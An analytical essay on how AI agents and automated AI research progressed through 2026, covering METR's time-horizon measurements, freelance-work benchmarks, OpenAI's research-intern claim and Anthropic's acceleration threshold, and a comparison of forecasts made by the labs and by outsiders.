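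The loop is simple enough that hobbyists soon built their own. AutoGPT, a free program that put GPT-4 in such a loop, became very popular in the spring of 2023, but it tended to repeat the same steps and seldom finished anything substantial. So the loop and the tools existed almost two years before Altman's forecast, but the agents built with them couldn't do much work.

### Why errors compound, and why code came first

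AutoGPT struggled mostly because it was unreliable. Errors accumulate over a long task, as LeCun described. An agent that gets each step right 99 percent of the time, and can't recover from a mistake, will finish a 100-step task only 37 percent of the time.

| Success at each step | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 35% | 0.003% | Practically never |
| 99% | 90% | 37% | 0.004% |
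| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 99.99% | 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

Karpathy, who had worked on self-driving at Tesla for five years, called this kind of progress a "march of nines". In his October 2025 interview with Patel, he said that each additional nine takes the same amount of work, and that Tesla had managed perhaps two or three in his time there. He meant this as a warning about how long agents would take. But each nine in the table also lets an agent do tasks ten times as long at the same success rate. If Karpathy is right about the work, the length of the tasks agents can do should grow exponentially with steady effort.

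An agent can also notice and fix its mistakes, as reasoning models do. If it makes a mistake on 1 step in 100 but repairs nine out of ten, its effective failure rate is 1 in 1,000 steps, and it finishes 90 percent of its 100-step tasks.

Coding came first largely because programmers already had ways of catching mistakes. Tests show whether a change has broken something, and version control lets an engineer undo it. A program that crashes also produces an error message, while an agent that books the wrong hotel gets none. Automatic checks help during training too, because they can provide the reward that RL needs. Epoch AI found that the recent acceleration in AI progress was concentrated in programming and mathematics, where a computer can verify the answers, and warned that other kinds of work may not have sped up as much.

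### How 2025 went

OpenAI released its first general agent, Operator, in January 2025 to American subscribers paying $200 a month. Operator looked at screenshots of a web browser and moved a virtual mouse, much as Universe's agents had. It scored 87 percent on simple tasks on live websites and 58 percent on WebArena, which sets harder tasks on mock shops and forums. On OSWorld, which tests ordinary computer work such as editing a spreadsheet, it scored 38 percent, while people score about 72 percent. Operator handed control back to the user for logins and payments. OpenAI merged it into a broader product, ChatGPT agent, that July.

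By October, Karpathy was saying that this would be the decade of agents, not the year. Agents, he said, lacked intelligence, could not use a computer properly and did not remember what people told them, so "it's just not working" (Coacci, 2025, *As workers fear for AI job cuts*). He thought fixing these problems would take about ten years.

Some of this disagreement was about definitions. Willison had accepted 2025 as the year of agents only the day before he wrote *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away* (2025). In it, he noticed that Karpathy meant something like an employee or intern one would hire, whereas Willison counts any model that runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal. Agents had clearly arrived by Willison's definition but not by Karpathy's, which is much closer to Altman's phrase about joining the workforce.

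Coding agents did much better that year, though OpenAI's did not at first. Brockman told Kantrowitz in 2026 that OpenAI had always had the best results in programming competitions but had neglected how people would use its models. He said the models had had no exposure to the messy code of real companies. In mid-2025 OpenAI assigned a team to collect training data and build practice environments that resembled actual software work, including interruptions. Brockman thought OpenAI had caught up with Anthropic by the time of the interview.

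Anthropic's revenue had meanwhile grown about tenfold in 2025, to between $9 billion and $10 billion, according to Amodei. Not all of that came from coding, but it is good evidence that companies were paying for something they found useful. Karpathy changed his mind too, at least about code. He wrote in February 2026 that coding agents basically didn't work before December and basically had worked since. If so, the agents Altman had expected in 2025 arrived that December, but only for programmers.

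### How long a task can an agent do?

The best long record of agents' progress comes from METR. Its researchers pay skilled professionals to do a set of tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and time them. They then give each model the same tasks, with six attempts at each, and fit a curve to the results. The curve can be written as:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^β)

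Here, t is how long the task takes a person, h is the model's 50 percent time horizon, and β (beta) sets how steeply the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. If h is two hours and β is 1, the model succeeds at half of two-hour tasks, 80 percent of half-hour tasks and a third of four-hour tasks. The horizon measures the difficulty of the work, not how long the agent runs. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that when agents complete a task, they are usually several times faster than people.

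In March 2025, Ziegler, Barnes, Chan and colleagues at METR estimated Claude 3.7 Sonnet's horizon at about 50 minutes and found that horizons had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019. At that pace, the best horizon would have reached about six hours by November 2026. Instead, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported horizons of up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks and a doubling time of about 3.6 months.

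The speed of this growth is more certain than the exact horizons. METR's older tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. Of the 31 tasks longer than eight hours in its January set, METR (2026) had timed people on only 5 and estimated the rest. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) cites a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95 percent range from 5.3 to 66. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) recalculated the trend while allowing for uncertainty in the human times. The doubling time never changed by more than 10 percent, but if the human times were all off in the same direction by as much as people usually differ from one another, the horizons would change by a factor of 2.3.

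The same proportional increase in the time a task takes people also doesn't always mean the same increase in difficulty for AIs. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, refitted the results for 228 tasks and 26 AIs, and found that tasks taking people between 2 and 30 minutes were almost equally hard for the models. Progress from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than progress from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold gains. This makes the growth before 2025 look faster than it was. It can't explain the growth since then, because the best models had already passed 30 minutes.

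The more serious limit is that each of METR's tasks has clear instructions and a result that a computer can score. The people METR times also know no more about the project than a new hire would, so an employee who knows the code well would often be faster. METR found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and the November update included some tasks that call for judgement. In one of them, models had to design new tests of AI, and METR's staff found none of the tests useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

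OpenAI's own staff get much less from agents than a 27-hour horizon would suggest. *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (The Rundown AI, 2026) reports that in October 2026, agents working without human intervention finished 46 percent of the two-to-four-hour research tasks that OpenAI's researchers gave them, up from 23 percent in March. That implies a horizon of two or three hours on this work. The agents' performance also varied widely by task. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that they failed 75 percent of complex coding tasks on the software that runs OpenAI's models.

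Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, concludes from such figures that extrapolations from METR's chart are badly misleading. He calculates that the extrapolated time horizon at 80 percent reliability was 26.7 hours in September, 133 times OpenAI's internal figure, which makes OpenAI's about 12 minutes. The gap is large, but this comparison probably exaggerates it. The 26.7 hours was extrapolated from another index, not measured by METR. And if more than a fifth of the tasks that people give agents are impossible or too badly described to do, no agent can reach 80 percent reliability at any task length.

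### Paid freelance work

The Remote Labor Index (Mazeika and colleagues, October 2025) tests agents on 240 paid freelance projects in fields such as architecture, animation, game development and data analysis. Each agent received the client's brief and files, and people judged whether a reasonable client would accept its work as at least as good as the freelancer's. The median project had taken the freelancer 11.5 hours and cost $200.

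In October 2025 the best agent passed on 2.5 percent of the projects. Many failed attempts had files that wouldn't open, missing parts or amateur-quality work. By November 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 passed on 41.3 percent, while Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra each passed on about 21 percent, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*.

An agent that fails most of the time can still be worth using. Suppose a client would normally pay a freelancer $200 for a project. The client instead spends $10 running an agent and $30 checking its work, and hires the freelancer only if the agent fails. The agent has to succeed more than 20 percent of the time to save money. With these made-up costs, the best agent of October 2025 would have cost the client an average of $35 extra per project, while Fable 5.2 would save about $43.

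The index also bears on why agents changed so little in 2025. Amodei told Patel that AI spreads quickly but not instantly, because large companies have to get legal approval, change security settings and rewrite old software. Patel called this "cope", arguing that an AI that can read all of a company's messages in minutes should be easier to bring in than a new employee. The index's first results support Patel, because its agents needed no legal or security approval, received everything the freelancer had received, and still failed at least 97 percent of the time. Amodei's explanation has become more plausible since then, because agents can now do more that companies could be slow to use.

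### Personal agents

The errands Weil had in mind took longer. OpenAI launched its personal agents, called Dots, in September 2026, and on 2 December opened them to subscribers paying $20 a month, according to Fortune's *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse*. Dots can browse the web, send email and buy things through whatever accounts the user connects. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said in October that more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set up accounts with its rival agent, Muse, within a month and a half, according to CNA's *Meta puts Muse agent at heart of AI strategy*. The number of accounts reflects people's curiosity but doesn't measure how often the agents get things right.

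### Did the levels arrive in order?

The first two levels arrived in order, with ChatGPT in 2022 and o1 in 2024. OpenAI then made real progress on level 4 while the agents level 3 requires, which can be left alone with a customer's affairs for several days, were still unreliable. It said in *Research acceleration* (September 2026) that it had built an automated "research intern", and its models were proving famous conjectures by October. If level 4 only means helping with invention, AlphaFold arguably reached it before ChatGPT existed.

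OpenAI seems to have ranked its levels by how impressive each kind of work is in a person. For AI, it matters more whether anyone can check the result and how many attempts the system gets. Suppose a model finds a correct proof in 1 attempt out of 100. In 500 attempts it has about a 99 percent chance of finding at least one, and a proof checker can identify it. An agent that books a hotel gets one attempt and spends the customer's money on it. A model can therefore be useful in mathematics long before it is reliable enough to be trusted with bookings.

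This explanation works much better for mathematics than for research in general, where it is hard to check whether a question is a good one to pursue. METR's finding about AI-designed tests fits this, since the judgement that level 4 also requires has lagged behind.

### The four tests

The labs were right that AI that uses tools can do work that a chatbot can't. The harness also affects performance, as GPT-6 Astra's two very different scores on ARC-AGI-3 showed.

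AutoGPT had shown by 2023 that running a model in a loop with tools was not enough to make a working agent. The models also needed reinforcement learning on long tasks, and Brockman's account suggests that training on clean problems didn't prepare them for messy ones.

Altman's timing was barely right for software and too early for most other work. Agents that pass 2.5 percent of freelance projects haven't joined the workforce, and agents didn't materially change the output of most companies in 2025. Karpathy described 2025 more accurately, but his ten-year forecast already looks too long for coding and may be too long for other computer work. Agents still don't keep learning on the job, which was one of the faults he listed, and his forecast runs until about 2035.

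The labs did not say in advance what an agent's work would cost. By October 2026 the median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 worth of agents a day at the prices OpenAI charges developers, or about $600,000 over 250 working days. Udinmwen reports up to $23,000 a day for the heaviest users. OpenAI's own costs are presumably lower than its list prices, but agents that work for hours still cost far more than a $20 subscription might suggest.

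## Is the current bet, AI that does AI research, going to plan?

OpenAI's researchers spend heavily on agents because the company is betting that agents will do the research that leads to AGI. Earlier bets each relied on a particular method, such as self-play or scaling, that turned out not to provide everything needed. The current bet doesn't specify a method. If AI can do AI research, its backers expect it to find whatever is still missing, such as a way for models to keep learning after release.

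Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, describes the end point as an AI system that designs and develops its own successor without human help. Anthropic said this had not happened yet and was not inevitable. Altman has called automated research the "core thrust" of OpenAI's research programme. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) similarly interprets Anthropic's plan for investors as that of a business that expects to lose to its rivals if it does not automate AI development.

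### The loop and what could slow it down

To improve a model, researchers think of a change, write tests to judge it, build the software to try it at scale, fix the bugs, and add the changes that work to the next big training run. An AI that is good at these steps helps produce a better model sooner, and that model helps even more with the next one. Suppose the first new model takes 12 months and each model doubles the speed of research. The following models would take 6 months, 3 months, 1.5 months and so on, so the whole endless series would fit into two years. This arithmetic is why some people expect an "intelligence explosion".

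The arithmetic fails if part of the work doesn't speed up. Suppose the 12 months consist of 5 months of writing code, 4 months of waiting for experiments and training runs, and 3 months in which people decide what to try and work out what the results mean. An AI that writes code ten times faster cuts the total to 7.5 months, a speed-up of 1.6. An AI that writes code instantly cuts it to 7 months, a speed-up of 1.7, and further progress in coding then changes nothing. Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law:

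total speed-up = 1 / (1 − p + p/s)

Here p is the share of the time that the AI speeds up, and s is how many times faster that share becomes.

To get past a speed-up of 1.7, the AI would also have to take over the deciding. That would leave only the 4 months of waiting, for a speed-up of 3. The lab could shorten the waiting by buying more chips, and the AI could shorten it by choosing better experiments, so that fewer are needed. So the loop depends far more on whether AI learns to choose good experiments than on how fast it writes code. Pachocki thinks progress will also increasingly have to wait until labs are confident that they can monitor their models, according to *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026).

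Anthropic says its engineers shipped eight times as much code per quarter in 2026 as they had on average from 2021 to 2025. In a note that METR (2026) published in July, Thomas Kwa considered what would happen if research needed code and other work in fixed proportions, and coding had taken half of the engineers' time. Even instant coding would then only double the amount of code, because the engineers would have only twice as much time for everything else. Since the code grew eightfold, the proportions can't be fixed. In Kwa's model, either coding had become at least 23 times faster and the extra code was worth little, or coding had sped up much less and the extra code was valuable. He noted that some of his colleagues disagreed with the model. We can't tell from the amount of code alone how much faster the research is going.

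### The target of September 2026

On 28 October 2025, Altman said in a livestream that it was "plausible" that OpenAI would have "an intern-level AI research assistant" by September 2026 and "a legitimate AI researcher" by March 2028, as quoted in Engadget's *OpenAI says it reached its goal of creating an automated research intern*. The Decoder reported that the intern was supposed to speed up human research significantly. OpenAI said in the livestream that the 2028 researcher would be capable of "autonomously delivering on larger research projects", according to TechCrunch's *Sam Altman says OpenAI will have a 'legitimate AI researcher' by 2028*.

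Outsiders cannot test whether a system is "intern-level." By the following March, a more definite standard had appeared. Heaven (2026), in *OpenAI is throwing everything into building a fully automated researcher*, described the intern as a system that handles tasks that would take a person a few days. In July, the OpenAI researcher Noam Brown told The Information that he would already choose the company's GPT-5.6 over a human intern for most tasks.

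On 6 September 2026, OpenAI announced that it had met the target. It defined a research intern as an AI that does "well-defined research tasks under human direction", including some that would take an experienced person several days.

The October 2025 definition was so vague that it is hard to say this one is narrower. OpenAI did not invent the few-days standard at the last minute, and most human interns also do well-defined tasks under direction. But the September definition does not state how often the system has to succeed or how much help it may receive. It also covers only what the system can do, whereas the original aim, as The Decoder reported it, included an effect on the speed of research. On speed, OpenAI wrote only that its data fit many staff members' impression that agents are "meaningfully accelerating" their work.

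The target for 2028 may have changed more. OpenAI now says it is building an automated researcher that can work "under human supervision", whereas in 2025 it promised an autonomous one. The two descriptions are compatible, since a professor supervises doctoral students who run their own projects, but the new wording would let OpenAI claim success with a system that people still steer heavily.

### What OpenAI measured

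OpenAI's best-known figure is that by mid-August its research organisation was using 3.1 workdays of agent time for every workday of human labour. At eight hours per workday, that is about 25 hours, or roughly one agent running around the clock for each researcher. Until June, the agents had run for less time in total than the people had worked.

*OpenAI now runs 3.1 AI-agent workdays for every human research day* (Popular AI, 2026) points out that this ratio measures how long agents run, not what they discover. An agent that runs all night without making progress adds as much to the total as one that finds a serious bug in that time. But agents often work faster than people, so a useful hour of agent time can be worth more than an hour of a person's. The ratio therefore neither shows nor rules out that research is going three times faster. OpenAI has since repeated the figure in a post for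 customers.

The number of experiments per researcher also reached a record in August. OpenAI acknowledged that its compute had grown significantly since 2025, and researchers with more chips would run more experiments even without agents.

The most informative data are on how often the agents succeed. OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge whether the agents had completed the tasks researchers gave them, and grouped the tasks by how long a person would need. Success rates generally rose between January and July, but in more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours, a person had to step in at least once. The definition of the intern includes tasks of a few days, which presumably need more help.

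Agents also do little of the choosing. High-level planning was a minimal share of the text they produced, though this understates how much planning they do, since deciding what to try next may take only a sentence. OpenAI also gave more direct evidence, writing that people still set the priorities, judge which ideas to pursue, and decide whether to scale up a system. In the 12-month example, agents are shortening the 5 months of coding and perhaps some of the waiting, because they also fix and monitor experiments. People still do most of the deciding, which takes 3 months. eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* calls the result a "parallel execution layer" around the researchers.

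OpenAI set and defined this target, measured the results and judged for itself whether it had succeeded. Still, the claim is modest enough that it is probably true, and OpenAI disclosed the human interventions and the growth in compute, which a pure advertisement would have left out.

### Anthropic's threshold

Anthropic defines its threshold by a rate of progress instead of a job title. According to Cotra (2026), *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, the safety policy that took effect in July 2026 sets two conditions. The company must observe or expect its AI to be improving twice as fast as in the fastest sustained period before AI contributed much to research, and AI, as opposed to more compute, must be a plausible cause of the speed-up.

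Anthropic wrote in its public risk report of August 2026 that AI had sped up its research considerably, though "not yet by a factor of 2". It showed METR a longer, private version, in which the central estimate was just below two, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but called it "plausible" that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated from numbers in the private report that one indicator implied a speed-up of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

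METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. METR's May review of the previous report was harsher, finding that the evidence did not adequately support Anthropic's conclusion (METR, 2026). Anthropic had relied on a small staff survey and counted a missing answer as a "no". METR still accepted the conclusion because later evidence from elsewhere supported it.

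Anthropic's next statements were for investors. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document a company must file before selling shares to the American public, is dated 26 October. In early November Anthropic told investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. In an amended filing on 10 November, it wrote that it had met the threshold. It based this on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, "rather than on what we have observed from current models".

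This claim is weaker than it looks, because the policy lets either observation or expectation count. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in its assessment of Anthropic, thinks the evidence METR published shows that the company had already crossed the line.

A filing like this deserves more weight than a blog post because American law makes a company liable to investors if the filing misstates or omits something material. Lawyers check it line by line, whereas OpenAI's post about its intern carried no comparable risk. But liability is better at preventing false statements of fact than mistaken expectations, which a company can hold honestly. Companies also have a legal reason to be cautious, because investors who were warned have less to sue about. And a company selling shares would like investors to believe that its research is speeding up. So Anthropic had both a legal and a commercial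 reason to say it had met the threshold. The filing is good evidence that Anthropic takes the acceleration seriously, but poor evidence of how large it is.

### What METR found

METR published its own estimate on 5 November. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, interviewed about fifteen employees, and reviewed internal data on test scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR accepted no payment, though Anthropic supplied free use of its models. METR did not ask to try the unreleased models itself.

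Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks. They would not have been surprised if the true speedup were 1.3 times or 3 times.

The public part of the evidence is Anthropic's version of an Epoch AI index that combines many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025 the score has risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. That interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. When METR changed its assumptions about the distribution of task difficulty, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of those versions fitted the data about equally well. When METR included models from every developer, the estimate was 1.4. The lower figure means either that Anthropic's earlier scores understated its models,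 which would exaggerate the later speed-up, or that other labs tune their models more closely to the benchmarks.

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80 percent of the current acceleration, and that other factors had played a large part in late 2025. If progress is now twice as fast as before and AI caused 80 percent of the increase, progress without AI would still be about 1.2 times as fast as before.

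In informal polls, Anthropic's staff said that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. This could be compatible with an overall doubling, because by Amdahl's law, making 55 percent of the work 12 times faster and leaving the rest unchanged would give a total speed-up of 2.0. One researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and now they try far more of them. Another employee thought hiring was probably the biggest cause of the speed-up.

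The public has to take much of this on trust. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) opens with a notice that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it removed confidential information that could help other developers go faster. METR controlled its own conclusions and could state where a redaction mattered, but it said readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

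The redactions matter most for the question of what could slow the acceleration. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) notes that Anthropic redacted the analysis behind this finding. Outsiders therefore can't check whether METR tested for the right bottlenecks.

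METR's assessment is still the best evidence about any lab's progress towards automated research. METR had no shares to sell or target to meet, saw data that outsiders had not, and published both a wide range and the disagreement within its team. Its finding also contradicted what many informed people expected. According to Mowshowitz, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

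### Reasons to doubt a rapid loop

A runaway loop would require the speed of progress to keep rising with each new model, and one doubling doesn't establish that. The unreleased models that METR included make a lasting change in speed more likely than a single jump, but progress could still settle at a higher, steady speed. If the acceleration compounds, what Cotra calls the naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, within a year. About a year of faster progress is too little data to tell whether the acceleration is compounding or was a one-time increase.

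Self-reported gains deserve particular suspicion. In a 2025 METR trial, experienced open-source programmers took 19 percent longer with AI tools than without them, yet believed the tools had made them about 20 percent faster. When METR tried to repeat the experiment with newer tools, many programmers refused to take part because they did not want to work without AI. METR (2026) thinks the tools probably speed programmers up more now, but calls its data very weak evidence of how much. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* raises similar doubts about an earlier Anthropic survey, questioning what people were asked and how long they spent answering.

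The gains are also largest where success is easiest to define. Udinmwen reports that agents at OpenAI completed 79 percent of tasks that involved checking on training runs, but only about a quarter of complex coding tasks. METR's estimate covers only well-specified tasks. Deciding which experiment should get a month of scarce compute is a poorly specified task, and the results are slow to arrive. Reinforcement learning, which made agents good at coding, needs many attempts with a clear reward, so it may take longer to teach agents that kind of judgement.

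The most direct evidence will arrive late. METR (2026) pointed out in July that faster progress in capabilities shows up only after a lab has built the improved model. If AI research done by AI has started to compound, the labs will see it in their internal models before anyone else does.

### The four tests

The bet seems to be heading in the right direction so far. METR's 80 percent is a subjective guess, but METR looked for other explanations and ruled out the most obvious one, more compute. AI research at Anthropic would almost certainly be slower today without AI.

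No one has tested whether automating AI research is enough to reach general intelligence, because no lab has run the whole research process without people. The theory is also unusually hard to refute, because if an AI fails to find the missing idea, its makers can always say that it is not yet good enough at research. One useful sign in the theory's favor would be a leading model that depends on a training method that an AI proposed and people had not thought of. Another would be research that keeps speeding up at a lab whose compute has stopped growing.

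OpenAI met its first target in the promised month, by its own definition and measurements. Most of Sutskever's 2017 forecasts did worse, but this target was only 11 months away and concerned a project OpenAI controlled, and OpenAI has usually been best at forecasts of that sort. The automated researcher is due in 15 months, and how plausible that is depends on which measure is extrapolated. If METR's time horizons keep doubling every 3.6 months, agents will manage well-specified tasks of about fifteen working weeks by March 2028. OpenAI's agents finish a little under half of its researchers' own two-to-four-hour tasks without help. The same rate of growth from there would bring them only to tasks of one or two weeks, which seems closer to an intern's work than a researcher's.

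Neither company has published a price for an automated researcher, but the running cost is rising fast. The median OpenAI researcher's daily use of agents cost about $600 in mid-August, and that use had roughly quadrupled by October. If agents take over more of the work, compute will replace salaries as the main cost of research, and labs will have to choose between using compute for agents and using it for the experiments the agents propose.

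## Have labs forecast AI progress better than outsiders?

People inside the labs see new models months before anyone else, which should help them forecast AI progress. But they also use their forecasts to raise money and hire people, which should make those forecasts less accurate. OpenAI set its own target for a research intern and judged whether it had met it, so a fairer check needs forecasts from people with less to gain from their predictions, such as academic researchers, professional forecasters and independent writers.

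Since about 2020, lab leaders have mostly been more accurate than these outsiders about what models would soon be able to do, but too optimistic about how soon those abilities would change the economy. Most of the dates either group has given for AGI are still in the future.

### How to score a probability

A flat statement, such as Sutskever's forecast that AI would completely solve robotics by 2020, is simply right or wrong. A forecast of 30 percent is harder to judge, because a single event can't refute it. Forecasters therefore use the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the probability p and the outcome o, where o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't:

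Brier score = (p − o)²

The score is an average over many questions. A perfect score is 0, the worst possible is 1, and someone who answers 50 percent to everything gets 0.25.

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, a non-profit, ran a tournament for 169 people. Some were experts in fields such as AI, and others were superforecasters, people with an exceptional record of predicting world events. One question was when an AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad. AI systems reached that standard in July 2025. According to the institute's later check, *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*, superforecasters had given this outcome a 2.3 percent chance and the domain experts 8.6 percent. Their scores on the question are:

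Superforecasters: (0.023 − 1)² = 0.955

Domain experts: (0.086 − 1)² = 0.835

If no AI had won gold, the scores would have been 0.0005 and 0.007, so the superforecasters would have gained almost nothing from being more confident.

A forecaster gets the best expected Brier score, where lower is better, by reporting the probability she believes. If she thinks an event has a 10 percent chance and says so, her expected score is 0.1 × 0.81 + 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.09. Saying zero would give 0.10, and saying 50 percent would give 0.25. Lab leaders rarely attach probabilities to their forecasts, so most of those forecasts can only be marked right, wrong or too vague to judge.

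### What models would soon be able to do

The tournament's forecasters also underestimated AI on three other tests, which covered contest mathematics, exam questions in many subjects and the understanding of long texts. Across all four tests, the superforecasters had given the actual results an average probability of 9.7 percent, and the domain experts 24.6 percent. The same progress in language models lay behind all four misses, so they aren't independent. One miss at 2.3 percent could still be bad luck, but that is a poor explanation for all four.

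These forecasters were too optimistic about some other technologies. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 to $4.50 a kilogram by 2024, but it cost $7.50. They also greatly overestimated how much carbon dioxide machines would capture from the air. On the 38 questions with known answers, individual forecasters did no better than simple rules that assume either that nothing changes or that the current trend continues, partly because many questions concerned unlikely events or slow-moving quantities.

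Not every outsider was so sceptical about the Olympiad. In early 2022 Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned for decades that AI could kill everyone, put the chance of a gold medal by 2025 at 16 percent or more. He was arguing with Paul Christiano, who had left OpenAI the year before and put it at about 8 percent. Despite having worked at a leading lab, Christiano did no better than the tournament's experts.

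AI researchers did quite well at first. In a 2016 survey, they estimated when AI would reach 32 milestones. Levermore (2023) checked their answers seven years later and gave the median forecasts a Brier score of 0.21. By his count, the researchers had expected 9 milestones by then, and 10 had happened. The score would have been worse if they had put every milestone 1.5 times further away (0.26) or closer by the same factor (0.29). But some of their longer-range forecasts have since failed badly. They expected that AI would not have even odds of routinely proving theorems fit for the top mathematics journals until around 2060, but the models of 2026 have produced several such proofs.

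Other outside forecasts have scored about the same. According to *Exploring Metaculus's AI Track Record*, the crowd on Metaculus, a forecasting website, scored 0.207 on yes-or-no questions about AI, and the site's own method of combining its users' forecasts scored 0.182. The policy researcher Miles Brundage gave himself 0.22 for his 2017 forecasts. These scores can't be used to rank the forecasters, because each comes from a different set of questions and some sets are easier than others. All of them are only a little better than the 0.25 one gets for always saying 50 percent, which shows that forecasting AI was hard.

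In *Review of my 2017 Forecasts*, Brundage (2018) explains that he did best where he could extend a numerical trend, and worse where he relied on "a small number of bullish experts". He joined OpenAI later that year.

The best-known insider forecast of a near-term ability has held up well. In August 2023, Amodei told Patel that in two or three years a model might seem "basically like a generally well educated human" to someone who talked to it for an hour. That meant between August 2025 and August 2026. In a Turing test in early 2025, judges took GPT-4.5 for the human in 73 percent of five-minute conversations when it had instructions to play a character. An hour-long test would be much harder, but the models of 2026 can discuss nearly any subject for that long.

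Amodei had also said that such a model might not be able to take over most AI research or seriously change the economy, and both caveats were right at the deadline. His prediction was explicitly about how the model would seem in conversation. If he had predicted a model with all the mental abilities of an educated adult, he would have been wrong in 2025, since *A Definition of AGI* gave GPT-5 only 57 percent on that standard.

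Legg's first near-term forecast did worse. At the end of 2011 he wrote that he expected an impressive "proto-AGI" within eight years. It would have basic vision, hearing, movement and language, nearly all of it learned, and it would solve simple new problems. DeepMind's Gato came close in 2022, three years late, but it couldn't process sound. Some readers of his forecast think someone could have built such a system by 2019 if anyone had really tried, though Legg's own lab was as well placed as any to try.

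The most impressive forecast of the period came from someone who had never worked at a leading lab. In August 2021, fifteen months before ChatGPT, Daniel Kokotajlo published "What 2026 Looks Like", an essay predicting the next five years of AI. He wrote that companies would tune large models into chatbots that were fun but that intellectuals considered shallow, and that investors would pour money into apps that mostly didn't work yet. Later, making models bigger would go out of fashion, and researchers would instead let them run longer before they answered. AI assistants would arrive in 2026. The essay was a good outline of what happened, including the development of reasoning models, which OpenAI first sold three years after it was published.

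Kokotajlo also made mistakes. He expected AI to match human experts at the negotiation board game Diplomacy in 2025, but Meta's Cicero was beating most human players in 2022. He predicted a bigger role for AI-written propaganda than it seems to have had. OpenAI hired him in 2022, and he left in 2024 because he no longer trusted the company to behave responsibly.

### Ninety percent of the code

In March 2025, Amodei told the Council on Foreign Relations that AI would be writing 90 percent of code within three to six months (between June and September 2025) and might be writing essentially all of it within a year.

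In February 2026, he told Patel that it had happened "at least at some places", including Anthropic and many of its customers. He remembered making the forecast eight or nine months earlier, but he had actually made it eleven months earlier. This small mistake moves the deadline to as late as December 2025, the month in which Karpathy thought coding agents had begun to work.

Nobody outside the labs seems to have measured the share of code that AI was writing in September 2025. The best earlier estimate comes from Simone Daniotti and colleagues, who trained a program to recognise AI-written code. They concluded that AI had written about 30 percent of the new Python functions that American programmers put on the code-sharing site GitHub at the end of 2024. For Amodei to be right about the industry as a whole, that share would have had to triple in nine months, which it probably didn't. He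 was right about his own company, if one takes his word for it, but he didn't limit his forecast to the most enthusiastic users.

The forecast also mattered less than most people thought. Patel pointed out that compilers, which translate source code into machine instructions, already write all the lines that computers run, so the share of lines written by machines is a poor measure of programmers' productivity. Amodei agreed and called his own forecast "a very weak criterion". He described harder ones, starting with AI writing all lines of code, which could happen without any engineer losing a job. The next were AI doing 90 percent of everything a software engineer does, then all of it, and finally a 90 percent drop in demand for engineers.

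### What it would do to the economy

Lab leaders have done worse when they forecast economic effects. Altman's claim that agents might materially change companies' output in 2025 was wrong for most companies. In May 2025 Amodei told Axios that AI could eliminate half of entry-level office jobs and push unemployment to between 10 and 20 percent within one to five years. That period ends in 2030, but the 2026 surveys show no effects on that scale.

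Companies have also overestimated AI's effect on jobs. According to McKinsey's *AI job losses fall short of forecasts*, 32 percent of company respondents in 2025 expected AI to reduce their workforce, but a year later only 14 percent reported that it had. Two-thirds of the 2026 respondents reported little or no change in employment because of AI, though 39 percent expect cuts in the coming year.

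In *Firm Data on AI*, a working paper from the University of Chicago's Becker Friedman Institute, nine in ten executives reported that AI had not affected employment or productivity at their firms over the previous three years. Executives expected it to raise productivity by 1.4 percent and cut employment by 0.7 percent over the next three. Their employees expected it to raise employment by 0.5 percent.

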